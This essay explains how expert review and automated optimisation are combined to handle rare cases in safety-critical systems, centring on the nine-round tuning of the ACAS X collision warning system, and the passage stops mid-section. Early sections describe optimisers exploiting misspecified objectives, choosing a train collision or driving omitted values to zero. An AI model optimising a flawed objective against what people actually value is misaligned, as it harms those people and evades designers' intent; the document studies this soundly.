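# Combining expert judgement and automated optimisation to handle rare cases in safety-critical AI

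## Why rare cases need both people and automated search

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft collision warning, car brakes or a radiotherapy machine, is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. Engineers design and test many of these systems with an optimiser, a program that searches for the behaviour or design that scores best on a stated objective. The objective is usually to minimise the total of a cost function, which assigns each outcome a number for how bad it is. For a collision warning, the function might assign a huge cost to a crash and a small one to each needless alarm. People choose these numbers, and everything the optimiser produces depends on them.

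Much of the difficulty lies in edge cases, which are situations that are rare in normal use and that a system is likely to handle badly. *Edge case* (2022), from the British standards body BSI, keeps the term for a rare but plausible value of a single parameter and calls a combination of such values a corner case. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, puts less weight on rarity in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. For a car that learned from data, he counts anything under-represented in the data as an edge case, even a construction worker's bright vest if the training routes avoided construction zones. His best example involves a person, a pole and a stop sign, which all appear in any decent training set, but the right behaviour depends on how they fit together. The car should stop for a pedestrian who is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop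 sign, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must stay put until the worker turns the sign round.

### What people lack and what optimisers lack

People cannot list every rare situation. Koopman describes the distribution of these situations as heavy-tailed, meaning that each one is improbable, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Companies first collected more data in the hope of eventually covering everything. Koopman thinks they have since learned, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, that they cannot.

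Computers can try far more situations than people can. Stanford AI Lab's *Black box safety validation* explains how to treat the search for failures as an optimisation problem. A simulator runs the system while an optimiser picks a sequence of disturbances, X, and a function c(X) measures how far the run was from breaking the specification. To favour plausible failures, engineers subtract a term for the probability of the disturbances, so the optimiser minimises c(X) − λp(X). People still have to choose λ, the weight on probability, and write the specification. If they leave a harm out of the specification, no amount of searching will identify it as a failure.

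*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what a faulty objective does. Two trains approach a junction where software controls two switches, so there are four possible settings. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains run straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one train, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them collide. If the software's objective matches these values for the three safe settings but assigns 1.0 to the crash, the optimiser will choose the crash.

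A wrong entry is harder to catch when there are more switches. Twenty switches give more than a million settings, so one wrong entry affects less than one in a million of them. Cross and colleagues prove that, where people regard no outcome as perfect, any check loose enough to let one wrong entry through can let through a catastrophic objective. The proof shows that such objectives exist, but not how often designers would write one. Still, an optimiser searches for the highest score, so it will act on an error that wrongly gives a setting the top score.

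Objectives more often go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which people care about several attributes, the objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one and score higher, so it would not yet have converged.

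Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective is the sum of only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimiser raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, real value rose at first and fell only later, so a short trial would have looked like a success.

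They also show that the outcome can improve if the person revises the objective at intervals as the state of the world changes. This is a theoretical argument for repeated human review, based on a simple model. Cross and colleagues credit Neth (2026) with the criticism that the model covers only objectives that omit attributes entirely, whereas a designer might include every attribute in a cruder form. The junction example suggests that including every attribute is no protection by itself.

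### The review loop

Designers in aviation, driving, medicine and language models have arrived at much the same routine. They state an objective, let an optimiser produce a design, and run the design in simulation or in limited service. Experts then judge a selection of the resulting cases, and the designers change something and start again. This helps because recognising a bad outcome is much easier than foreseeing it. At the railway junction, a signalling engineer who looked at one run would see a collision with a score of 1.0 and know at once that the objective was wrong, without needing to know the correct penalty for every setting in advance.

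The designers decide what to change based on what the experts saw. If the system did what the cost function rewarded and the result was still bad, the cost function needs correcting. If the simulator moved the trains in a way that real trains never move, the model of the world is wrong. If a learned component has seen too few examples of some situation, it needs more data. Choosing the wrong fix can waste the whole round, because more data will not correct a cost function that rewards collisions.

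Mykel Kochenderfer, whose early work led to the aircraft collision warning system ACAS X, describes a similar sequence in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025): simulate thoroughly, deploy in a few places, use the experience to correct the simulation, then expand. He adds that one can always run more simulations and can't be certain the model hasn't missed something.

Engineers have not fully adopted this routine for systems that use machine learning. The fullest account is *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee of the National Academies. Conventional safety engineering lists the hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, adds safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable, and verifies the result against written requirements. A learned component has no written specification of what it should do, only training examples.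 Training usually minimises the average error over those examples, which, as the National Academies explain, makes the component more accurate on common cases but more prone to mistakes on rare ones. The committee recommends dividing the operating environment into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm.

It also calls for an "outer loop" around any system that works in an open world, where new kinds of object and event keep turning up. The loop has to detect novelties, work out what they are, gather data on them and retrain the system. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, stresses that this takes human organisational processes as well as automated ones.

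The National Academies compare a leading image classifier, which gets 97.0% of a standard set of test photographs right, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The comparison is rough because the 97% comes from a 2019 paper and describes one component, whereas a complete system can combine cameras with radar and other safeguards so that one component's mistake does no harm. But the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million, so the gap is large even if the comparison is imprecise. The committee described the field as of the end of 2024 and did not focus on chatbots, so its findings apply most directly to vehicles, aircraft and medical machines.

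### The arithmetic of scarce attention

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 cases, and experts look for failures by reading cases at random. The chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. The experts would therefore need to read about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five minutes a case, this would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person, and they would find three failures on average.

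As a general rule, testing must last about three times the average interval between failures. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied this rule to New York's taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet that covered 122.8 million miles without such a crash would give only 60% confidence that it was as safe as the taxis. Reaching 95% confidence would take roughly 400 million miles. Koopman and Wagner call these test lengths optimistic because the formula assumes that failures are independent and that the testing resembles real use.

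An automated filter can greatly reduce the number of cases experts have to read. Suppose a million cases contain ten failures, the same rate as before, and a filter flags 1% of the cases and catches 90% of the failures. Experts then read 10,000 cases in about 830 hours and find nine failures, if they recognise every one they see. About one in 1,100 flagged cases is a failure, ninety times the rate in the unfiltered set. Reviewers still have to stay alert through more than a thousand harmless cases for each failure.

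The tenth failure is among the 990,000 cases that the filter did not select, so no expert sees it. To have a 95% chance of finding it by random reading, experts would have to read 940,500 of those cases, which would take 78,000 hours, more than anyone will spend.

A random check of the unflagged pile is still worth some effort because the 90% figure is an estimate, usually based on failures that engineers already know about. If experts read 10,000 unflagged cases and find no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate in the pile is below about three in 10,000. The whole pile could still contain nearly 300 missed failures, so a check of this size can reveal that a filter has broken down but cannot confirm that it missed only one failure. If the missed failures share a cause, such as a type of road user that the filter was never built to detect, the filter will keep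 missing all of them.

### Which cases to review first

Since experts cannot read everything, designers need an order of priority. Safety engineers already treat risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, which the National Academies express in one place as the product of harm and probability. Ranking cases for review takes two more quantities, the chance that review changes the outcome and the time that review takes:

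priority = probability of failure × severity × chance that review changes the outcome ÷ review time

Suppose a rare case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure of severity 1,000, and a ten-minute review has a 50% chance of changing the outcome. Its priority is 0.05 (0.001 × 1,000 × 0.5 ÷ 10). A more common case has a 1 in 10 chance of a failure of severity 1, and a three-minute review has a 90% chance of changing the outcome. Its priority is 0.03 (0.1 × 1 × 0.9 ÷ 3), so the rare case goes first. If the warning for the rare case tends to arrive too late, so that review changes the outcome only one time in ten, its priority drops to 0.01 and the common case goes first.

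The outcome should include effects on future cases. A run that ended harmlessly by luck may lead to a repair that prevents many later failures, and Koopman insists that a potentially severe event remains a safety problem even when nobody gets hurt. The rule's inputs are also less reliable than its arithmetic, because severity is a human judgement expressed as a number and the probability of failure often comes from the system under review.

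### Why a model's own confidence is a weak guide

Sending experts the cases in which the model's confidence is low works tolerably for familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a common object, but poorly for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Part of the reason is how a typical classifier computes its confidence. The network gives each possible answer a raw score, z, and a function called softmax converts the scores into values that sum to one: p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j). Raw scores of 8, 2 and 2 give the top answer a confidence of 99.5%, and so do scores of −2, −8 and −8, because only the differences between scores matter. The output therefore doesn't show whether the network found little support for all three answers.

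*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows the effect on two images from a deliberately difficult collection. A standard classifier got both wrong, with confidence of 86.9% and 94.95%. A network designed to represent its own uncertainty also misclassified images from the collection, but with confidence of 32.93% and 3.96%. A few chosen images can't show how common the problem is, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from papers published between 2016 and 2024.

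A well-calibrated model can still fail on rare cases. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. It can get 1,000 out of 100,000 such answers wrong and still be perfectly calibrated, even if those errors include all of the hundred strangest inputs. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that statistical guarantees for learned models hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

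Engineers can add a separate novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the known types. But networks tend to learn only the features their training task required, so the detector may miss an object that is new in some other way. The National Academies conclude that the accuracy of such detectors depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. Formal rules for passing uncertain decisions to a human reviewer have the same weakness if they rely on the model's confidence being accurate.

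Designers therefore need other ways of choosing cases, including random samples, deliberate searches for failure and records of near misses. But an automatic log can fail to record near misses. Dietterich imagines a car that must keep two metres away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps aside, so the car measures a gap of more than two metres and records a normal drive. A person watching the video would recognise the near miss.

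## An aircraft collision warning system tuned over nine rounds

Designers who are replacing an existing system can also use it as a baseline, running the old and new systems on the same situations and reviewing the cases where the two behave differently. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this for ACAS X, the planned replacement for the collision warning system that large aircraft have to carry. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of this work over fifteen months. In each round, the team optimised the new system, compared it with the old one, inspected the differences and changed the cost function.

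### Rules that people wrote by hand

The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is a backup for when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have both failed. Its development took decades. A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, California, killed 82 in 1986. The US Congress then made TCAS compulsory. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it.

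TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), the software then extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time to closest approach and the distance by which the aircraft will miss each other. An intruder 12,000 feet away and closing at 500 feet per second, for example, is 24 seconds away. If both numbers are small, TCAS models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough. The crew hears an instruction, called an advisory, such as "climb, climb". TCAS can later strengthen,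 weaken or reverse it.

Aircraft don't always fly in straight lines and pilots don't always respond after five seconds, so engineers added many special rules for the exceptions. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that by 2010 nobody could give the reason for some of these rules. It also describes a repair to one part of the logic that had unexpected effects on other parts. The last revision, Version 7.1, made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

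A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 exposed one of the gaps. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the pilot told to climb followed a controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow TCAS to do so. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, though the 2012 article argues that making TCAS robust in general would take a different kind of design.

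### A table that a computer calculates

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Its engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, together with a cost function, rather than rules about when to climb. A computer then works out the best action for every situation in the model and stores the results in a lookup table, which the equipment on board consults once a second. To change the system's behaviour, the engineers change a cost or part of the model and rerun the calculation, which took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012.

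The mathematical framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and costs. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out an early research version, simpler than the system that followed, with five state variables:

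- h, the altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own
- ḣ₀, the vertical speed of one's own aircraft
- ḣ₁, the vertical speed of the other aircraft
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft are closest horizontally
- s(RA), the advisory in force and the seconds left before the pilot acts on it

A table cannot hold infinitely many altitudes and speeds, so the engineers divided each range into steps. They used 21 values for each of the first three variables, 41 for the time and 23 for the advisory, which gives about 8.7 million states.

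The system can give no advisory, or it can tell the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Once an advisory is in force, it can also strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse it or end it.

The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ one second later. In this model, an aircraft whose pilot is not following an advisory makes small random vertical accelerations, with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The computer approximates this randomness with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has probability 1/3. In the other four, which have probability 1/6 each, one aircraft accelerates up or down by a fixed amount. Pilots respond to a first advisory after exactly five seconds and to a changed advisory after three.

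The system receives a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalty is 0.01 for issuing an alert, 0.009 for strengthening it and 0.01 for reversing it. The system receives a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an alert, which encourages it to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily".

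The computer finds the best actions by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. With no seconds left, the cost of a state is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 0 if they are not. The computer then steps back one second. For each state, it takes each action in turn and adds the action's immediate cost to the average cost of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the lowest total:

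J(k, s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × J(k − 1, s′)]

Here C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and J(k, s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k seconds left. The computer has already calculated the costs for k − 1 seconds, so each step is simple arithmetic. The aircraft could follow more paths through the model than there are particles in the universe, but the computer never has to list them, because all the paths through a state share the one cost it has calculated for that state.

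### When an alert is worth its cost

Suppose two aircraft have reached the last second at which an alert could still help. The chance of a collision is 0.02 without an alert and 0.002 with one. If the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an alert, alerting has an expected penalty of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012. Not alerting has an expected penalty of 0.02, so the system alerts.

If the engineers raise the alert cost to 0.02, the total cost of alerting is 0.022 and the system does not alert. It alerts only when the alert cost is below 0.018, the amount by which the alert reduces the risk. An engineer who sets the alert cost at 0.01 has therefore decided that pilots should accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one collision.

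Earlier in the encounter, the system can also wait and alert later. Suppose the aircraft have a three in four chance of starting to diverge within a second, in which case the danger passes. Otherwise, the collision risk rises to 0.08, and an alert at that point cuts it to 0.008. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.008) = 0.0045, well below the 0.012 for alerting at once.

The expected costs of different options can be close. In one simulated encounter in the 2011 report, a descend advisory had an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory. The system issued the descend advisory, but a slightly different alert cost could have changed the timing.

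The alert cost sets the balance between safety and nuisance alerts. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied it in a cautious version of the method, which plans for the worst of three models of aircraft motion. When they raised the alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1, the share of simulated encounters with an alert fell from 96% to 83%. The share that ended in a near mid-air collision rose from about 0.03% to 0.29%, still well below the 1.13% for TCAS in the same kind of simulation.

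### Uncertain positions and unpredictable pilots

So far the example has treated both aircraft's positions as known. The 2011 report models the TCAS sensor as having typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing, and altitude readings come in steps of 25 feet. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities with each new measurement. It looks up the cost of each action in every possible state, averages those costs weighted by probability, and takes the action with the lowest average.

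Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft are in a safe state, where silence has no penalty and an alert has a penalty of 0.01. There is a 40% chance that they are in a dangerous state, where the penalty is 0.05 for silence and 0.015 for an alert. The average penalty is then 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 for silence and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.015 = 0.012 for an alert, so the system alerts. If it considered only the most likely state, which is the safe one, it would stay silent.

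This calculation relies on the simplifying assumption that all uncertainty will disappear after the present second. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected this to do little harm, because the choice of advisory barely affects how well the sensors can locate the other aircraft.

They also replaced the punctual pilot with one who has a one in six chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory, for an average delay of five seconds. A table the computer had optimised for the punctual pilot led to more near mid-air collisions when the simulated pilots behaved differently. Tables that allowed for variation were less affected.

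Nobody can check 8.7 million states by reading them, so the engineers plotted small slices of the table, with colours for climb, descend and no alert. The plot for two aircraft in level flight had two odd features. One was that the system never alerted in the last five seconds before a collision, because the model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, which makes a later alert useless. This period without alerts shrinks if the model allows for faster responses.

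The other was a notch at the far edge of the alerting region, where the aircraft were at nearly the same altitude and the system waited before alerting. TCAS had no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay made sense because a short wait shows which aircraft will end up higher and so avoids an advisory that the system would later have to reverse. The experts had to work out the reason for each oddity before they could tell whether it was an improvement or the result of a bad assumption.

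The new method outperformed TCAS in early simulations, but the margin depended heavily on the test. In a million head-on encounters, there were 3 near mid-air collisions with the new method and 169 with TCAS. This test favoured the new method because the computer had optimised its table for the same simple model that generated the encounters. In encounters that the researchers generated from a model of recorded radar data, with realistic sensor errors, the new method had about half the risk of TCAS and alerted in 20% of encounters, against 50% for TCAS. This was still a large improvement, but it gave little indication of whether pilots would trust the advisories.

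### How the team chose encounters to inspect

The people who tuned ACAS X knew both flying and software. Holland, who led the evaluation and tuning, was a commercial pilot and flight instructor, and Olson had been an Air Force pilot for 22 years. Experts from several organisations had also reviewed the requirements for TCAS and the lessons from its years in service.

They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. They also measured how much the alerts would disrupt normal traffic and how acceptable pilots would find them. Acceptability measures included the number of reversals and the number of altitude crossings, in which an advisory takes the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots had singled out both as troublesome when TCAS was new.

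In each round, the team ran TCAS and ACAS X through identical encounters. Near mid-air collisions are too rare in real traffic to give a reliable risk estimate, so the team assessed safety using millions of encounters generated from a model based on nine months of US radar data. To assess disruption and acceptability, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy airport regions. They also had smaller models of particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, and a flight simulator where people could try out the timing of the alerts.

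The team could not inspect every recording by hand, so over the whole effort they looked at hundreds of encounters, less than 1% of the total. Holland and colleagues found individual encounters most useful when ACAS X behaved very differently from TCAS. Choosing encounters this way was sensible because TCAS reflected decades of decisions about what pilots would accept, so a large difference was likely to be either a mistake in the new system or an improvement the team needed to understand.

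When a reviewer found bad behaviour in one encounter, the team described it in general terms and had a program search the whole set for it. This let a few hundred inspections influence how the team judged 100,000 encounters.

After each full assessment, the team listed the areas where ACAS X fell short, ranked the changes they wanted and passed them to the people who set the costs. Those people worked out which terms of the cost function governed the behaviour, adjusted them and recalculated the table. If no existing term covered a problem, they could add one. The target was for ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

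### Ten reversals in 21 seconds

Reversals were the worst problem in the first round. A reversal is sometimes necessary, because the other aircraft may move into the escape path after the first advisory. But pilots find reversals surprising and may hesitate to follow them. The first version of ACAS X produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict.

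The penalties in the 2011 model's cost function help to explain how an optimiser could produce such a sequence. Ten reversals at 0.01 each add up to 0.1, so they lower the total cost if they cut the chance of a collision by more than ten percentage points. The calculation also includes only future penalties, so a tenth reversal is penalised no more than the first. No term covers the confusion of a crew that has already heard several contradictory instructions.

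In the 2011 model, a pilot takes three seconds to act on a changed advisory, so they would barely have begun to follow one advisory before the next arrived.

In the cost function, the team raised the cost of a reversal, which made all reversals less common, and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost. This amounted to a ban, because an optimiser will never choose an action with infinite cost, however high the risk of collision. The ban is strict, since a second reversal might occasionally prevent a collision. TCAS, the older system, also allows only one reversal when the first advisory no longer gives enough separation, so the team in effect restored that limit.

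To enforce the ban, ACAS X has to track whether it has already reversed. A Markov model has no memory beyond its state, so the state must record any past event that a rule depends on.

The experts still had to decide which single reversals were acceptable. They simulated a pilot who followed advisories in the standard way, so that a slow or disobedient response could not be the cause of a reversal. A reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and created an unsafe vertical chase. Otherwise, the first advisory had been wrong, and the team needed to correct it.

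Rules like these are precise enough for a program to apply. It can count the encounters with more than one reversal, or check whether the other aircraft changed course before a reversal. The final results include several such counts. For example, complex sequences of alerts were 98% less common than with TCAS.

### Other costs that were missing or too low

Another problem was that ACAS X issued climb and descend advisories more often than TCAS in the first three rounds, even though it alerted less often overall. These advisories are the most disruptive because the crew has to change altitude. An instruction to level off is usually less disruptive because crews often intend to level off anyway.

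The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current and advised vertical speeds. The optimiser then replaced many climbs and descents with milder advisories. This is a practical case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theoretical result about omitted attributes, since optimisation sacrificed something pilots cared about until the experts added it to the objective.

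Crossings took several rounds to correct. The first version issued 54% more crossing advisories than TCAS and reversed many of them soon afterwards, which added to the reversal problem. Crossings are safest when the aircraft are approaching each other vertically at high speed and will pass through the same altitude before the crew could prevent it. The team changed the costs to favour crossings only in suitable encounters, and the last version issued 53% fewer crossing advisories than TCAS. In nearly 40% of the encounters where TCAS issued a crossing advisory, ACAS X gave no alert. The team found that in many of these the aircraft were going to pass at a safe horizontal distance.

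One recorded encounter shows how TCAS and ACAS X differ. The equipped aircraft is descending while another climbs towards it, and both crews intend to level off 500 feet apart. TCAS instructs the crew to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, then to level off. ACAS X alerts a little later and gives only one instruction, to level off, which the crew already planned to do.

Parallel runways needed a larger change. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012 that, in an interim comparison after six rounds, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. The designers had not included such approaches in the model because they are dangerous only when someone makes a mistake. Adjusting the alert cost for all traffic would have affected every other kind of encounter, so the designers developed a separate table for this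 procedure. The crew can apply it to the aircraft on the neighbouring runway and keep normal protection against all others.

### Results after nine rounds

With TCAS, the risk of a near mid-air collision was 3.60% of the risk with no system. With the last version of ACAS X, it was 1.48%, which is 58.9% lower. Near mid-air collisions that the system caused by moving an aircraft out of a safe path fell from 1.62% to 0.809%.

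The 1.90% that Holland and colleagues give for collisions TCAS failed to prevent seems to be a misprint. It would make the TCAS total 3.52%, but they state a total of 3.60%. A figure of 1.98% would give the stated total and also fit the 66% improvement they report for ACAS X on this measure.

The text and summary table of the 2013 paper also disagree on several other results:

| Measure | Change from TCAS, main text | Change from TCAS, summary table |
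|---|---|---|
| All alerts | −50% | −59% |
| Disruptive alerts | −28% | −28% |
| Alerts when aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically | −67% | −67% |
| Alerts when aircraft level off 1,000 feet apart | −55% | −71% |
| Reversals | −68% | −65% |
| Altitude crossings | −53% | −53% |
| Strengthened advisories | +6% | +6% |

The overall reduction in alerts looks more likely to be 59% than 50%. The abstract also gives 59%, and the lower figure would be hard to explain when the reductions by type of operator range from 52% for business jets to 64% for regional airlines. None of the discrepancies changes the direction of a result.

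Strengthened advisories rose, so ACAS X missed its target of matching TCAS on every measure. Holland and colleagues attribute the rise to the preference for mild advisories. ACAS X starts with the gentlest instruction that should be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging, whereas TCAS often starts with a strong instruction and weakens it later. In the recordings, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. The exchange seems reasonable, but people had to decide whether to accept a worse score on one measure for the sake of the others.

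All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS by the risk ratio, including the first, which had ten reversals. If the team had looked only at the collision figures, they could have stopped after one round with a system that pilots might have learned to ignore.

### What a comparison with TCAS can miss

The comparison works best for finding problems that only the new system has. If both systems gave an advisory that pilots disliked, the comparison would not flag the encounter. The team reduced this weakness for safety by examining every simulated near mid-air collision, including those TCAS had also failed to prevent. They had no equally complete check for acceptability.

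The recordings were also biased, because the 2012 article describes them as encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They show where ACAS X would avoid an unnecessary alert, but include few encounters in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. The reductions in alerts may therefore look larger than they would in ordinary traffic. The recordings are also weak evidence that ACAS X created no new areas of frequent alerts around New York, since they leave out most of the places where TCAS did not alert. The main safety figures came from encounters that the team generated from models, which were not selected for TCAS alerts.

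Both systems were also tested with the same standard model of how pilots respond, so the comparison did not cover crews that ignored an advisory or did the opposite, as happened at Überlingen. Holland and colleagues left tests with more varied pilots for later, along with further stress testing, a deliberate search for conditions that make a system fail.

The nine rounds took fifteen months, or about seven weeks each, although the computer needed only minutes to calculate a new table. Much of the work was assessing the system's behaviour and finding costs that would correct it. An expert could say that ten reversals were unacceptable, but the team still had to put a number on the cost of one reversal, and they did much of this by trial and error. They planned to automate part of the adjustment.

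## Turning experts' choices between designs into numerical weights

Even if the ACAS X engineers had asked experts for the weights directly, they would still have needed most of their trial and error. Experts could reasonably give many answers to how many needless alerts are worth accepting to prevent one collision, and the optimiser may produce very different systems depending on the answer. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, asked experts the easier question of which complete designs they preferred, and worked out the weights from their choices. This is a form of preference elicitation, which means inferring what people value from the options they choose.

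The penalties in the ACAS X cost function determine when the system alerts. They are easy to confuse with the weights, which represent how much people care about each result that engineers measure in simulation, such as the rate of near mid-air collisions. A search program adjusts the penalties to get the best weighted result, so it needs the weights before it can start.

### Finding good designs with few simulations

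Finding out how a set of penalties will perform requires a computer simulation. In Lepird's work, one evaluation took 20 to 25 minutes on a grid of 512 computing nodes. A genetic algorithm, which produces new designs from the best earlier ones, might need 50 generations of 100 designs. At 25 minutes each, those 5,000 evaluations would take nearly three months.

Surrogate modelling needs far fewer simulations. Engineers simulate a few dozen designs spread across the range of possible penalties, and a computer fits a statistical approximation to the results that is quick to compute. Kriging, the usual type, assumes that designs with similar penalties perform similarly. For any untested design, it gives a predicted score, ŷ, and a standard deviation, s, which is larger where there are few simulations nearby.

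The program then simulates the design with the highest expected improvement on the best score so far. If lower scores are better, this is

expected improvement = (best − ŷ) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (best − ŷ) ÷ s

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. Suppose the best score so far is 10. One candidate has a predicted score of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives an expected improvement of 0.20. Another has a worse predicted score, 10.5, but a standard deviation of 2, which gives an expected improvement of 0.57. The program therefore simulates the second candidate, adds the result to its data and refits the approximation.

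### Automated tuning for parallel runways

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) applies this method to the version of ACAS X for parallel runways. TCAS alerts so frequently during parallel approaches that pilots often switch off its climb and descend instructions. Over six months in 2010 and 2011, parallel approaches accounted for 92.6% of the TCAS advisories that researchers detected around San Francisco.

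ACAS X had 46 adjustable settings. Smith picked eight that seemed relevant, measured the effect of each and kept the five that mattered most. The program tested 40 spread-out combinations and then chose 80 more, one at a time. It scored each combination on 100,000 simulated approaches to runways 3,000 feet apart:

score = 0.95 × risk ratio + 0.05 × rate of needless alerts

The best combination, the 103rd, had a risk ratio of 0.0014. It allowed 2 of the 1,429 near mid-air collisions that would have happened with no system, compared with 7 for TCAS. It alerted needlessly in 12.9% of encounters, compared with 35.8% for TCAS.

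Smith had tuned it on those encounters, but it also did better in two sets he had not used for tuning. In the more realistic set, it allowed 3 near mid-air collisions, compared with 17 for TCAS, and gave needless alerts in 4.2% of encounters instead of 18.1%. Smith thought experts could probably have guessed which way to move each of the five settings, but not how far.

The tuned system still failed in some extreme cases. In one, an aircraft turned towards its neighbour at three degrees per second in the worst possible position. The system had nine seconds to alert and took ten, and the two aircraft passed each other with 63 feet of vertical separation. A score that averages over 100,000 encounters gives a case like this very little weight, which is one reason to search for extreme cases separately.

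The weights of 95% and 5% came from judgement. Smith reran the search with five other pairs of weights and also ranked designs by hand. The second column below, calculated from his weights and encounter counts, shows how many extra needless alerts would cancel out the benefit of preventing one near mid-air collision.

| Weights on risk and needless alerts | Needless alerts equal to one near mid-air collision | Near mid-air collisions with best design found | Rate of needless alerts |
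|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% and 2.5% | 2,690 | 1 | 17.0% |
| 95% and 5% | 1,310 | 2 | 12.9% |
| 92.5% and 7.5% | 850 | 3 | 13.1% |
| 90% and 10% | 620 | 3 | 12.8% |
| 85% and 15% | 390 | 4 | 11.6% |
| 80% and 20% | 280 | 8 | 10.3% |

These exchange rates apply only to Smith's encounters, where he set dangerous mistakes to occur far more often than they do in real traffic. Some of the differences between rows come from chance in the search. The design in the third row is worse on both measures than the one in the second, so the second row's design would have scored better even under the third row's weights. With only 120 evaluations, the search for the third row did not find that design.

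Smith rejected the design in the first row because he thought one fewer near mid-air collision didn't justify about 4,000 more needless alerts. He didn't need an exact exchange rate between alerts and collisions to decide, because he could compare the two designs directly. He recommended learning the weights from experts' preferences in later work.

### From choices to weights

Lepird starts by giving every metric a score that depends on its value, m, and a target, t. The utility of a design, meaning its overall value, is the sum of these scores multiplied by their weights:

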